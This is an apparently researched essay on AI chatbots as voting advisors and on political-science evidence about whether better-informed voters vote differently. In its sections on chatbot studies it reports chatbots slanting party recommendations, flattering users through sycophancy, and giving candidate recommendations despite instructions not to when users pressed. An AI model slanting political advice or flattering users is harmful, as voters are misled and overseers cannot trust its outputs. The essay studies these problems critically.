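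Atkinson and Saproza gave the survey answers to Gemini 3 Flash in batches of 20 people and asked it which party each person should vote for. Its choice matched the formula's best party for just under 70% of people. Compared with how people had voted, following Gemini's advice would have raised congruence for just over half and lowered it for about 12%. A little over a third had already voted for the party it named. The average gain was 7.84 points, a little less than the difference between the two parties in the example. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, so the advice would have helped most where ignorance is probably greatest.

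The recommendations also had a slant. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of people, while the formula recommended it to about 19%, and around 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. The gap between Gemini's recommendations and the actual vote is weak evidence of bias, because three policy questions can't capture many of people's reasons for avoiding a party. The gap between Gemini and the formula is stronger evidence, since both were supposed to use the same information.

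Even so, Gemini may not have been wrong about all of these people. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters whom the formula matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP. The formula picks the party whose positions are closest to the voter's, but some theories of voting hold that people prefer a party that takes their side strongly over a closer but more moderate one. If Gemini learned that idea from its training text, it would recommend the AfD to more opponents of immigration. Atkinson and Saproza also suggest that the AfD's heavy media coverage may have given the party more weight in the training data. Users can't tell which explanation is right, whereas anyone can look up a VAA's formula and object to it.

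It is also unclear whether Gemini was given people's actual votes. Atkinson and Saproza state that they gave it only preferences and priorities, but their description of the files also lists the party each person had voted for. If Gemini received the votes, it may have copied some of them, which would make its advice look closer to real voting than it was. Copying would not explain why Gemini named the AfD about twice as often as people had voted for the party.

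### Why the same parties keep coming up

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found a stronger slant before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It compared four chatbots with two established voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer (*AP warns*, 2025). The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The split was 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). De León, Votta and colleagues (2025) report that several parties, including the Christian Democrats, hardly ever came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

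The Dutch results resemble the German ones. The chatbots could tell left-wing voters from right-wing voters, but they tended to recommend one party on each side. They were likely to recommend the PVV to a conservative voter whose views best matched the Christian Democrats.

To look for a cause, Sho Miyazaki and the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall gave four models 36,300 invented voter profiles in the final week of Japan's 2026 snap election. The profiles varied in gender, region and political views. Hall describes the results in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), on the blog freesystems. Changing a profile's stance on one policy moved a party's share of the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved it by 7 points at most. The models thus responded mainly to policy, as a voter would want. But they overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese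 Communist Party to left-leaning profiles, although several other parties held similar positions on the issues tested. Newer models from four companies did the same.

Hall's explanation starts with what the models can read. Japan's major newspapers want payment for their work, so they try to block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages. The Communist Party leaves its daily newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, open to everyone. A chatbot that searches for news about defense policy therefore finds the party's coverage more easily than independent reporting. When Miyazaki and Hall asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models often classed the party's site as news. The party's account of itself and its rivals could then enter the recommendation as if it were neutral reporting.

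The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The party's site was among the most cited, but a direct test would block the models' access to it and check whether they then recommended a wider range of parties. A small party can be a voter's best match, and a VAA that never recommended small parties would also be biased, so the party's 0.9% share of lower-house seats, which Hall also stresses, seems irrelevant. The fact that similar parties got so few recommendations is better evidence of slant.

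A small advantage may be enough to cause this. Suppose four parties suit a voter almost equally well, and a chatbot was trained on slightly more favorable material about one of them. If it names only the best match, it can end up recommending that party nearly every time. A VAA typically shows a ranked list with scores, so the voter can see that the top four are almost tied. Chatbots could do the same, and their answers would be only slightly longer.

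Different chatbots don't always lean the same way. Robinson describes a BBC Wales test in which ChatGPT steered an invented floating voter toward Labour or Plaid Cymru, while Grok steered the same voter to Reform UK. Whether such errors point in the same direction matters greatly for election results, as a later section explains.

### Refusing to recommend

The simplest remedy for slanted recommendations is for chatbots to stop recommending how to vote. The Dutch authority called on chatbot providers to do this, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Brazil's electoral court went further and banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026).

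Chatbots' refusals to give voting advice have been unreliable. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked explicitly, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually did so when pressed. McQue (2026) reported the same problem for NPR just before the midterms, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, four of the five chatbots NPR tried listed candidates to vote for. Refusals that fail after repeated requests give companies some defense against criticism but don't protect persistent users.

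If chatbots' refusals to give voting advice did work, voters would lose some help, especially in minor elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, prepared for a local school board election by uploading an hour-long video of a candidate forum and asking a chatbot which candidates were the closest match. Few voters would watch the whole video, and nobody builds a VAA for a school board election. People with little interest in politics would probably lose the most, since they gained most from Gemini's advice in the German study.

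In early 2026, midway through States United's second round, Google AI adopted a milder form of refusal. It stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the share of answers that recommended the state's official election site fell from 56% to zero, because there was no longer any text to recommend it in. Dropping the summaries removed a source of errors, but it also removed voters' guidance on which link to trust.

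### Better documents and data

Grounding a chatbot in trusted documents should help most with facts and party positions. In the June test, when models answered practical questions without citing any source, only a third of their answers were complete. But grounded chatbots are only as current as their documents. Nearly every model made mistakes on Arizona's deadline, even though all of them could search the web. Peters and colleagues cite earlier tests, some of them on chatbots already open to the public, in which answers deviated from official party positions in 25% to 54% of cases. A chatbot may retrieve the wrong passage or misread the right one.

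Grounding also makes chatbots somewhat less useful. A chatbot that draws only on manifestos can report what a party promises but not whether it kept its last promises. A new party with a two-page program also gets thinner answers than an old one with two hundred pages. The Dutch authority found a similar problem in its follow-up on the March 2026 municipal elections, where chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson attributes this to the lack of information about local parties.

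Hall proposes that election commissions or nonpartisan groups publish party positions in a standard machine-readable format that any chatbot could look up. VAAs already collect such data. The Wahl-O-Mat had more than 21 million users in 2021, which suggests that voters and parties accept the method. If every party answered the same questions in the same format, a party with an openly accessible newspaper would have less of an advantage. This seems the most promising remedy for the problem in Japan, although parties would still have an incentive to publish material elsewhere on the web to influence AI systems.

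With the same data, a chatbot could explain the issues and work out the voter's positions and priorities, and a published formula could then calculate the match. Anyone could check that calculation, as with a VAA. The chatbot could still introduce slant earlier, for example by influencing which priorities people state. Voters would also lose some freedom, because the formula can only use issues on the list. Someone whose main concern is a hospital closure might be matched on three subjects they care little about.

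### How much judgment an advisor should use

Even with better data, developers must decide how a chatbot should treat politicians' claims. Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional election in Florida. It declined to recommend anyone, gave practical information, and offered to compare the candidates' positions with Hall's values. Hall considers this an improvement on earlier models but criticizes the comparison for repeating candidates' stated priorities without checking their voting records. A campaign could exploit such an advisor by filling its own website with agreeable statements.

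Hall suggests four principles for a better AI voting advisor. It should accept the values a user states rather than infer them from traits such as age or location. It should check candidates' claims against their records and independent evidence. It should separate disagreements about facts, such as whether immigration lowers wages, from disagreements about values, and leave the latter to the user. It should also say when it has too little information to judge. These principles are meant to prevent both sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, and the replacement of the user's priorities with the advisor's own.

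The principle about checking claims would add the most value and also carries the most risk. Someone has to decide which votes count as breaking a promise and which economists to believe, and a slant in those decisions would be harder to detect than a wrong deadline. Checking claims also requires independent reporting, which many news sites now block chatbots from reading. Relying on declared values has a drawback too, because many real users will arrive without clear priorities, unlike the Germans in Atkinson and Saproza's data, who had already turned their views into numbers. An advisor that accepts only what these users declare can't help them much, and one that asks about their priorities will influence the answers through its choice of questions. Asking is probably still worth doing, provided the chatbot shows users the resulting list and lets them correct it.

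### Company policies

AI companies have so far concentrated on practical facts. According to the blog anchorchange, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that, starting in the fall, ChatGPT would use information on registration, voting locations and deadlines from the nonprofit Democracy Works, and that it would show vote counts from The Associated Press on election night. Anthropic directs Claude users who ask about such matters to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. The blog's author, who sits on the board of Democracy Works, acknowledges that these arrangements mainly cover procedure and that candidate information is harder.

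The October test suggests that the arrangements had not solved even the procedural problem. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information roughly one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, although both companies disputed parts of the findings. About 6% of all answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Earlier results are weaker evidence about these policies because De la Fuente and colleagues tested most of their models through the connections software developers use, which may lack safeguards built into the consumer apps.

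Sending people to an official site or a partner adds a step, and some will not take it. This is clearly worthwhile for polling places, since a chatbot usually doesn't know the user's address. A larger drawback is that companies focus on big national elections. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that this leaves out primaries and local elections, where voters have fewer alternatives.

### What the law covers

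Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk any system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or people's voting behavior. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their risks to elections. Peters and colleagues note that no standard audit exists for chatbots that give voting advice, so it is unclear how a company would show that its chatbot had done well.

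Whether Annex III covers a chatbot depends largely on the word "intended". A chatbot built to recommend parties might be covered, although its makers could argue that it is meant to inform voters, not influence them. The case for covering a general chatbot is weaker, because its maker offers it for every purpose and may have told it not to recommend candidates. The law could therefore place its heaviest duties on small, grounded election tools and lighter ones on the general chatbots that most people use. This might deter nonprofits from building the election tools. The Digital Services Act partly makes up for this, because it applies according to a service's size rather than its purpose.

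Erikson also worries about paid influence, since OpenAI is testing ads in ChatGPT, and recommends requiring chatbots to disclose who paid for a political message and how they targeted it. The EU already has such rules for political advertising, and major platforms responded by banning political ads there. If strict rules on voting advice similarly led AI companies to stop offering it, voters would lose its benefits as well as its risks.

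Independent audits, which Erikson also recommends, would leave the advice available. An auditor could feed thousands of voter profiles to a chatbot, compare its recommendations with those of a published formula, and report which parties gain and lose. The German study did roughly this, at a scale a university department could afford. The auditor could do this without deciding which party anyone should support, but would have to choose a formula, and parties that do badly under it would have good reason to argue for another.

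## Why better-informed voters might vote the same way

Correct advice can change an election only if voters choose partly based on what they learn. *Democracy for Realists* (Achen and Bartels 2016) argues that few voters have stable policy views, that those who judge governments by results do it badly, and that voters usually start from loyalty to a party or social group and form their opinions to match. This contradicts the folk theory of democracy, in which people elect leaders who share their policy preferences and what the majority wants becomes policy. If the book is right, lack of information is not the main obstacle to voting for the party closest to one's views, and even a very accurate AI advisor would change few votes.

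### Whether voters have stable views

The classic evidence comes from Philip Converse's 1964 analysis of surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions three times between 1956 and 1960. If people had kept their opinions, the correlation between one interview and the next would have been close to 1. Party identification was much more stable than policy opinions, with a correlation above 0.7, compared with a range from a bit under 0.3 to a bit under 0.5 for policy questions.

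Small changes in a question's wording also change people's answers substantially. Achen and Bartels report that in the mid-1980s, 63% to 65% of Americans said the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 20% to 25% said so about "welfare". Before the 1991 Gulf War, almost two-thirds were willing to "use military force", but fewer than 30% were willing to "go to war". An AI advisor that matches voters to parties has to choose how to word its questions, and for many voters that choice could decide the match.

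Some of the instability comes from the surveys. Even people with settled views give varying answers to a vague question, as Achen himself pointed out in 1975. In 2008 Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder combined the answers to dozens of questions into two broad positions, one economic and one moral, which evens out this noise. They found stable preferences and strong evidence that people vote on them. Achen and Bartels object that the analysis assumed that opinions cause votes and did not allow for the reverse. Their objection to the finding about votes is fair, but it weakens the finding about stability less.

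Better-informed people have steadier opinions. In an American survey that reinterviewed people between 1992 and 1996, the average correlation between earlier and later answers was 0.60 for the best-informed fifth and 0.25 for the least-informed fifth. This could mean that an AI advisor would help people form firmer views. Achen and Bartels think instead that well-informed people have mainly learned what their party's supporters are supposed to believe. We can't tell from these correlations which interpretation is right.

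### Judging governments by results

Voters without policy views could still hold governments to account by reelecting those that did well and removing those that did badly. This takes little knowledge of policy, but voters have to distinguish the effects of a government's actions from luck. To test whether voters can do this, Achen and Bartels looked for misfortunes that no government could have prevented.

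In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and some beach resorts reported vacancy rates of 75% in high season. President Woodrow Wilson was running for reelection that November. Achen and Bartels compared his vote across 20 counties, controlling for his 1912 vote and for the urban counties where Democratic bosses had turned against him. Wilson did 3.2 percentage points worse in the four beach counties than elsewhere, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 5.2. In Ocean County, one of the four, he lost about 13 points in four beach towns and half a point in ten towns nearby. For comparison, Herbert Hoover lost 12 points in New Jersey because of the Great Depression.

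In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) disputed nearly all of this. They collected 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and estimated that an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They then reran the New Jersey county analysis in 396 ways, such as by changing which counties counted as beach counties. The effect was smaller in 91% of these versions and not statistically significant in 74%. They also examined 593 state-level presidential results with no recent shark attack and found a significant difference between coastal and inland counties in 27% of them. A coastal drop like Wilson's would therefore appear about one time in seven without any shark attacks.

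The Ocean County result depended on excluding one town, Seaside Park. Achen and Bartels left it out because they believed it had split in two between the elections, but Fowler and Hall found that its boundaries had not changed. With the town included, the effect fell from 12.8 points to 5.6 and was no longer statistically significant. When Fowler and Hall pooled all four beach counties, they found that beach towns had not turned against Wilson any more than their neighbors had.

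In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that most shark attacks have no bearing on their claim, because they expect voters to punish a president only when a misfortune causes real losses and somebody blames the president for it. They also tried several other ways of adjusting for immigrant and urban voters, and the effect stayed close to three points. They also found that residents of Seaside Heights, a settlement next to Seaside Park, legally belonged to a mainland township whose polling place was more than 11 miles away by two trains. When Seaside Heights held its first election in 1913, the township had no list of the settlement's voters. Seaside Heights residents had presumably voted in Seaside Park until then, so Seaside Park's electorate did change.

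This seems convincing about Seaside Park, where 90 people voted in 1916. The comparison of coastal and inland counties is harder to dismiss. Achen and Bartels answer that coasts differ from inland areas for familiar political reasons, and that their critics name no such reason for New Jersey in 1916. But if coastal counties often differ from inland ones, a three-point gap in one state in one year is weak evidence for any particular cause. The dispute continues, most recently in *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026).

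The broader argument has support besides the shark attacks. Using 26 presidential elections from 1900 to 2000, Achen and Bartels estimated that an average amount of drought or excess rain in a state reduced the vote for the president's party there by 0.7 percentage points, and an extreme amount by about 1.5. The main estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but a version that also accounts for earlier years meets it. They also found that voters judge the economy almost entirely by income growth in the months before an election and ignore most of the president's term.

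Even a solid finding of this kind need not mean that voters are irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) points out that events outside politicians' control change what voters can learn about them. Suppose ten mayors all have good enough reputations to win reelection in a normal year. A flood then reveals that three of them handle emergencies badly, and voters remove those three. The flood has lowered the reelection rate from 100% to 70%, even though no voter blamed a mayor for causing it. The argument fits floods and droughts better than shark attacks, because governments can do more about disaster relief than about sharks.

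An AI advisor might help voters who assign blame by mistake by answering questions such as how much influence the president has over gasoline prices, or how incomes changed over the whole term. It would do little for voters who are simply angry, and Achen and Bartels suspect that most voting on results is closer to taking out anger on whoever is in office.

### Party first, opinions after

Achen and Bartels prefer to explain this by group loyalty. "Ideas flow downward to the people," Achen says in Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016). In their view, people typically acquire a party in childhood, often along with a religion or a region, and then adopt the party's opinions. They cite white Southerners' long departure from the Democratic Party, which scholars usually attribute to civil rights policy. In a 2016 essay adapted from the book,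 Achen and Bartels stress that even whites with moderate racial views came to feel that the party no longer belonged to people like them.

Party loyalty can also affect beliefs about plain facts. The US budget deficit fell by more than half during Bill Clinton's first term, yet most Republicans in a 1996 survey said it had grown. Moderately informed Republicans answered less accurately than the least informed ones.

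Voting with a group can still be sensible. *The Group Foundations of Democratic Political Behavior*, a critique of Achen and Bartels, argues that group politics depends on a shared grievance that politics could address. A union member who votes as the union recommends may know little about labor law and still be voting for better pay.

Voters tend to agree with the party they vote for, but there are several possible reasons. They may choose the party for its policies, adopt the policies of a party they already like, or wrongly believe that the party agrees with them. Richard Brody and Benjamin Page set out these possibilities in 1972, and a survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

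### Learning a party's position and adopting it

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz tried to separate voting on policy from following a party by using surveys that interviewed the same people more than once. A voter may favor a party without knowing that they disagree with it on some issue, and then find out during the campaign. Someone who votes on policy should now think less of the party, while a loyal follower should keep supporting it and change their opinion on the issue. Because the first interview recorded the voter's original opinion, a later one can show whether they changed that opinion or their view of the party.

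*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz, 2009) found that when campaigns or news coverage taught some people where the parties or candidates stood on an issue, they often adopted their own side's position. The paper reexamined four cases in which campaigns or coverage had seemed to make people judge politicians by a particular issue, and found little sign of that effect. Lenz's book *Follow the Leader?* extended the work to more elections, including some in Britain and the Netherlands. A University of California account of the book, *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), reports that voters responded to how well they thought a politician had performed, for example on economic growth, but rarely left a favorite candidate over policy. Lenz warned that, if so, politicians may feel little constraint on the policies they pursue.

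This makes it hard to judge an AI advisor by voter-party congruence, which can rise without anyone switching party. The invented voter in the previous section scored −14 with Party A and −23 with Party B. If this voter supports Party B, switching to Party A raises congruence by 9 points. Staying with Party B and adopting its position on taxes raises it by 20, because taxes matter most to this voter and the party's position is four steps from the voter's own. In a study that measured opinions only after the advice, the second outcome would look like the bigger success, so researchers also need to record opinions before people see the advice.

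Lenz acknowledged that some voters care deeply about policy but seem to choose their candidate before the campaign begins. Surveys taken during a campaign would mostly miss their decision. Tesler (2015) argues in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* that the outcome depends on how firmly people hold an attitude. When people get new information, they judge politicians by the attitudes they hold firmly, but change their loosely held opinions to fit what they already believe. In a survey experiment reported in *Priming Under Fire*, Hart and Middleton (2014) found that approval of a president on one issue affected overall approval, and not the reverse. But their experiment concerned judgments of performance, so it doesn't directly contradict Lenz on policy positions.

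If Tesler is right, an AI advisor would change people's votes mainly on issues they already feel strongly about. People are also most likely to know the parties' positions on those issues without help, so there may be few votes to change.

### Beliefs that cost the voter nothing

The economist Bryan Caplan offered a less forgiving explanation in 2007. Rational ignorance describes voters who don't bother to learn. Caplan argued that many voters also hold false beliefs because they enjoy them, for example the belief that foreigners cause their country's economic troubles. People usually give up such beliefs when acting on them becomes expensive. A manufacturer who refuses on principle to buy cheaper foreign parts loses money, but a voter who supports a harmful tariff loses almost nothing by it, because one vote almost never decides the result. The voter keeps the belief as long as

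pleasure of the belief > p × L

where p is again the chance that this vote decides the election and L is what the voter would lose if the mistaken policy won. With the figures from the earlier example of rational ignorance, the belief costs a tenth of a cent. Caplan called this rational irrationality.

His main evidence was a 1996 survey that asked economists and the general public the same questions about the economy. The public was much more pessimistic about foreign trade, for instance, and thought foreign aid seriously hurt the economy, while economists thought it hardly mattered. If the economists were right, the public's errors leaned in one direction, so they would not cancel out. But the survey doesn't show that people enjoyed these beliefs. They may just have found the economists' reasoning unfamiliar, in which case a patient chatbot could help.

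If Caplan is right about the motive, making information easier to get won't help much, because it doesn't make being wrong any worse for the voter. A voter who is attached to a false belief will avoid asking about it or look for a chatbot that agrees, which sycophancy makes easier to find.

### How uninformed voters could still choose well

Voters may also need only one fact, such as who supports a measure, to vote much as they would if they had studied it. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures to reform insurance, most of them long and technical. For a study published in 1994, the political scientist Arthur Lupia questioned 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. Voters who knew few details of the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like those who knew the details. Voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position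 voted differently.

A party label is the most common shortcut of this kind. Achen and Bartels doubt that shortcuts are generally reliable. They cite President Gerald Ford, who bit into a tamale in Texas without removing the husk. Samuel Popkin, who studies how voters reason, thought this gave Mexican-American voters a good reason to suspect that Ford didn't understand them. Achen and Bartels answer that nobody knows whether the mistake accurately reflected Ford's attitudes. The insurance industry's position was a better shortcut because the industry had money at stake and voters knew which outcome would benefit it.

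Achen and Bartels also report an estimate by Richard Lau and David Redlawsk that about 70% of American voters choose the presidential candidate who best fits their own stated preferences. This is less impressive than it sounds, because tossing a coin between two candidates would achieve 50%. The estimate also takes voters' opinions as given, so someone who copied their opinions from a party and voted for its candidate would still count as having chosen the best fit.

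Anthony Fowler, the other critic of the shark study, argued in 2020 that much apparent party loyalty is policy voting. Someone who wants lower taxes and stricter abortion laws could vote Republican in every election without feeling any attachment to the party. Because the American parties are far apart on many issues, discovering one disagreement would seldom make the other party a better match. Party loyalty and policy voting would both lead people to keep voting for the same party, so that pattern alone can't show which explanation is right.

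Lenz's finding is harder to explain this way, since a person who votes on policy would seem to have no reason to change an opinion to suit a party. Voters may treat the position of a party they trust as evidence about which policy is better. This isn't foolish on an unfamiliar question, such as how to invest Social Security funds, an issue in the 2000 campaign. An AI advisor could weaken the habit by giving arguments to people who want to judge for themselves.

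### What each view predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations of an AI advisor that gives accurate and balanced answers:

| If this is mainly true | A typical voter who gets good advice | Where votes would change most |
|---|---|---|
| Party and group loyalty lead | keeps the party and finds better reasons for it | Contests where no party or group gives a lead |
| False beliefs are pleasant and free | avoids the advice or looks for agreement | Almost nowhere |
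| Shortcuts already work | confirms the choice | Contests without familiar shortcuts |
| Party voting is policy voting | usually confirms the choice | Close matches between parties, and primaries |
| Voters lack information | moves to a more congruent party | Wherever people misjudge the parties |

Only the explanation in the last row predicts many changed votes in an ordinary party contest, so an experiment that finds no change is consistent with all the others. If shortcuts work, voters were already choosing well and lost little by being ignorant. If party loyalty drives their votes, they may keep supporting a party that works against their interests and become better at defending it. Researchers have to track opinions as well as votes to tell these explanations apart. Opinions that move toward the voter's own party suggest loyalty, while no change in either opinions or votes fits shortcuts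 or policy voting better.

Several of these views do not easily explain why the young Americans without a party kept the same preferences after learning the parties' positions from a chatbot in 2024. Party loyalty is not an obvious explanation, though some of them may have leaned toward one party for good policy reasons without accepting its label.

Party loyalty can't help voters choose in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and it often helps little on a ballot measure or in a nonpartisan school board race. An AI advisor could matter more in these contests, sometimes just by answering one question about who is paying for the campaign. The answer would be a shortcut of the kind Lupia studied.

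Voters may also switch parties more readily in countries with many parties. Much of the evidence for party loyalty comes from the United States, where changing parties usually means joining the other side. A German conservative who moves from the CDU/CSU to the FDP gives up much less and may not feel disloyal. Advice could then move many votes between parties with similar views while hardly changing the balance between left and right.

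## What informing voters has done to their votes

Researchers have tested in two ways whether people would vote differently if they knew more. Some compare the votes of well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise similar. Others give information to randomly chosen voters and later ask them how they voted. The comparisons generally show larger effects than the experiments, and part of the gap seems to arise because people who become informed also differ in other ways that affect their votes.

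### Estimating an informed vote

An informed-vote estimate is a statistical estimate of how people would vote if they knew as much as the best-informed people like them. Larry Bartels, co-author of *Democracy for Realists*, produced the best-known estimates in *Uninformed votes* (1996). The method needs an election survey that records each person's vote, political knowledge and social traits, such as age, income, religion and union membership. The researcher fits a model of this form:

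P = F(a + b × K + Σ (c + d × K) × X)

P is the probability that a person votes for one of two candidates, K is the person's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and X is a social trait. Each trait has its own c, which measures how the trait relates to the vote among people who know nothing about politics, and its own d, which measures how much that relationship changes as knowledge increases. The sum covers all the traits, and the function F turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. After fitting the model to the data, the researcher sets K to 1 for everyone, leaves their traits unchanged, and recalculates P.

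Suppose 60% of voters own their homes and 40% rent. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out F and suppose the fitted model for Party A is

P = 0.50 − 0.10 × K + 0.30 × K × R

where R is 1 for renters and 0 for homeowners. Voters who know nothing split evenly in both groups. As knowledge rises, homeowners move away from Party A and renters move toward it.

| | Homeowners | Renters | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
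| Share of the electorate | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Average knowledge (K) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Vote for Party A now | 44% | 58% | 49.6% |
| Vote for Party A if K = 1 | 40% | 70% | 52.0% |

Party A narrowly loses the real election but would win if everyone were fully informed. Being fully informed changes a voter's probability of choosing Party A by an average of 7.2 points, but the overall result changes by only 2.4 points because one group of voters moves toward the party and the other moves away from it.

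Bartels found the same pattern in the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Individual voters' probabilities of choosing a candidate differed from the estimates for fully informed voters by about ten percentage points on average. *The Irrational Electorate* reports that the national vote differed from the informed estimate by an average of three points, which is enough to change the winner of a close election. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats did almost two points better.

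It is plausible that incumbents have an advantage, since people may hesitate to support a challenger they know little about. If the estimate is right, better-informed voters would remove sitting presidents somewhat more often. But only five sitting presidents ran in these elections, and four were Republicans, so it is hard to separate the effect of incumbency from that of party.

In 1998 the political scientist Scott Althaus applied the method to more than forty survey questions about policy and concluded that a fully informed public would answer many of them differently.

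### Whether knowledge causes the difference

These estimates compare different people instead of tracking the same people as they learn. Two women of the same age, income, religion and region may still differ in their values or in how much they enjoy thinking about politics. If that difference leads one to follow the news and also to vote Democratic, her vote will look like an effect of her knowledge, even though giving the other woman the same facts might not change her vote. Bartels also measured knowledge using the impressions of interviewers, who may have overrated confident talkers.

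One way to test the method is to replace knowledge with something that should be irrelevant, such as the number of adults in a person's household. In surveys from the five presidential elections between 1992 and 2008, household size significantly improved the model's fit in three. A model can therefore pass the usual statistical test without measuring an effect of information. This doesn't rule out an effect of knowledge, since household size may reflect aspects of people's lives that affect their votes.

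Unmeasured differences could also hide some of the effect of knowledge, so the estimates aren't necessarily an upper limit. They probably describe an electorate in which everyone resembles people who have followed politics for years. Giving everyone a chatbot a month before the election would be a much smaller change.

Martin Gilens avoided part of this problem in 2001 by giving facts to randomly chosen survey respondents. People who learned that crime had been falling were less likely to want more spending on prisons, and people who learned how little of the budget went to foreign aid were less likely to want aid cut. The facts had more influence on people who already knew a lot about politics, perhaps because they could more easily see the policy implications. However, Gilens measured opinions in the same survey that gave people the facts, and opinions on issues like prisons may not affect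 how people vote.

### Field trials on politicians' performance

Metaketa I was a group of randomized field trials that tested whether information changes votes in real elections. Independent research teams planned seven trials in six countries and agreed in advance how they would combine the results. They completed six, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico, but could not carry out the one in India. Shortly before an election, the teams gave voters information about politicians, mostly about how incumbents had performed. In Brazil, for example, flyers told voters whether auditors had approved their mayor's accounts. Other teams used videos or text messages. The trials covered tens of thousands of voters.

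The teams counted information as good news if it was better than the voter had expected and bad news if it was worse. Good news should have increased support for the incumbent and bad news reduced it. Thad Dunning and colleagues reported in 2019 that the pooled effect was close to zero in both cases and not statistically significant. They found no clear effect on turnout either.

The information may have failed to change what voters thought of the politicians. Dunning and colleagues found little sign that it altered people's views of incumbents' honesty or effort, and if those views stayed the same, voters had little reason to change their votes. Voters may also have believed the information but cared more about other things. In Brazil, survey respondents said they would punish a hypothetical mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but voters who received this news about their own mayor did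 not do so, perhaps because jobs, health services or loyalty to a local political family mattered more to them.

The results are discouraging for anyone who expects facts about performance alone to change elections. They are a less direct test of AI advisors, because the researchers chose what information voters received. A voter who cares about the local clinic can ask a chatbot about it, whereas a flyer about municipal accounts doesn't cover it. But the flyers also reached people who would never have asked anything.

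### What happens when people use voting advice applications

Voting advice applications (VAAs) are the closest precedent for AI advisors, and many people already use them. More than half of voters did so before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, according to Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. They expressed most effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. For example, if 70% of people who don't use a voting advice application (VAA) vote, their odds of voting are 70 to 30. With an odds ratio of 1.87, using a VAA would raise turnout to 81%, and with 1.24, to 74%.

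| Effect of using a VAA | All studies (95% interval) | Experiments only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in the election | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
| Changing one's vote | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

The most likely reason for the gap is that people interested in politics are more likely both to use a VAA and to vote. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz doubt the largest turnout estimates partly because door-to-door canvassing, which involves a personal conversation, raises turnout by only about 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points, and a few minutes on a website would be unlikely to do much more.

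The experiments also leave a lot of uncertainty, with only five for each outcome. From a starting turnout of 70%, the interval runs from a fall to 68% to a rise to 80%. VAA use had an average correlation of 0.09 with knowledge of parties' positions, with an interval that just includes zero, and only one of the four studies behind that average was an experiment.

Many of the experiments also had weaknesses that could hide real effects. Researchers usually encouraged a random group to use a VAA, but some people ignored the request and others used one without being asked. In a Swiss study that Germann and colleagues cite, 83% of the encouraged group used a VAA, but so did 69% of the control group. If using the tool made an outcome 10 percentage points more likely, the two groups would differ by only 1.4 points.

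Counting how many people change their vote can also understate the effect of advice, because advice can persuade people to stay with a party. Suppose advice leads five voters in a hundred to switch to a closer party and stops another five from switching to a more distant one. Ten people would end up with a better match, but the number of switchers would be the same as without the advice. To detect this, researchers need to know which party the tool recommended to each person, or would have recommended to people who didn't use it. Most of the earlier experiments didn't have that information.

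### The 2024 British experiments

Germann and colleagues designed an experiment around these problems during the 2024 UK general election. About ten days before the vote, they sent a random half of 3,350 survey participants to a VAA called WhoGetsMyVote. This half had to enter a code from its results page to finish the survey and get paid, so almost all of them completed the VAA. The control group answered the same 25 policy questions but received no advice. The researchers could then work out which party the VAA would have ranked first for each person in the control group, and compare how people in the two groups viewed their top-ranked party.

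| Effect on the voter's top-ranked party | Right after use | Three days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close it seemed on policy, from 0 to 10 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it, from 0 to 10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share of people choosing it | +3.7 points | +3.0 points | +1.6 points |

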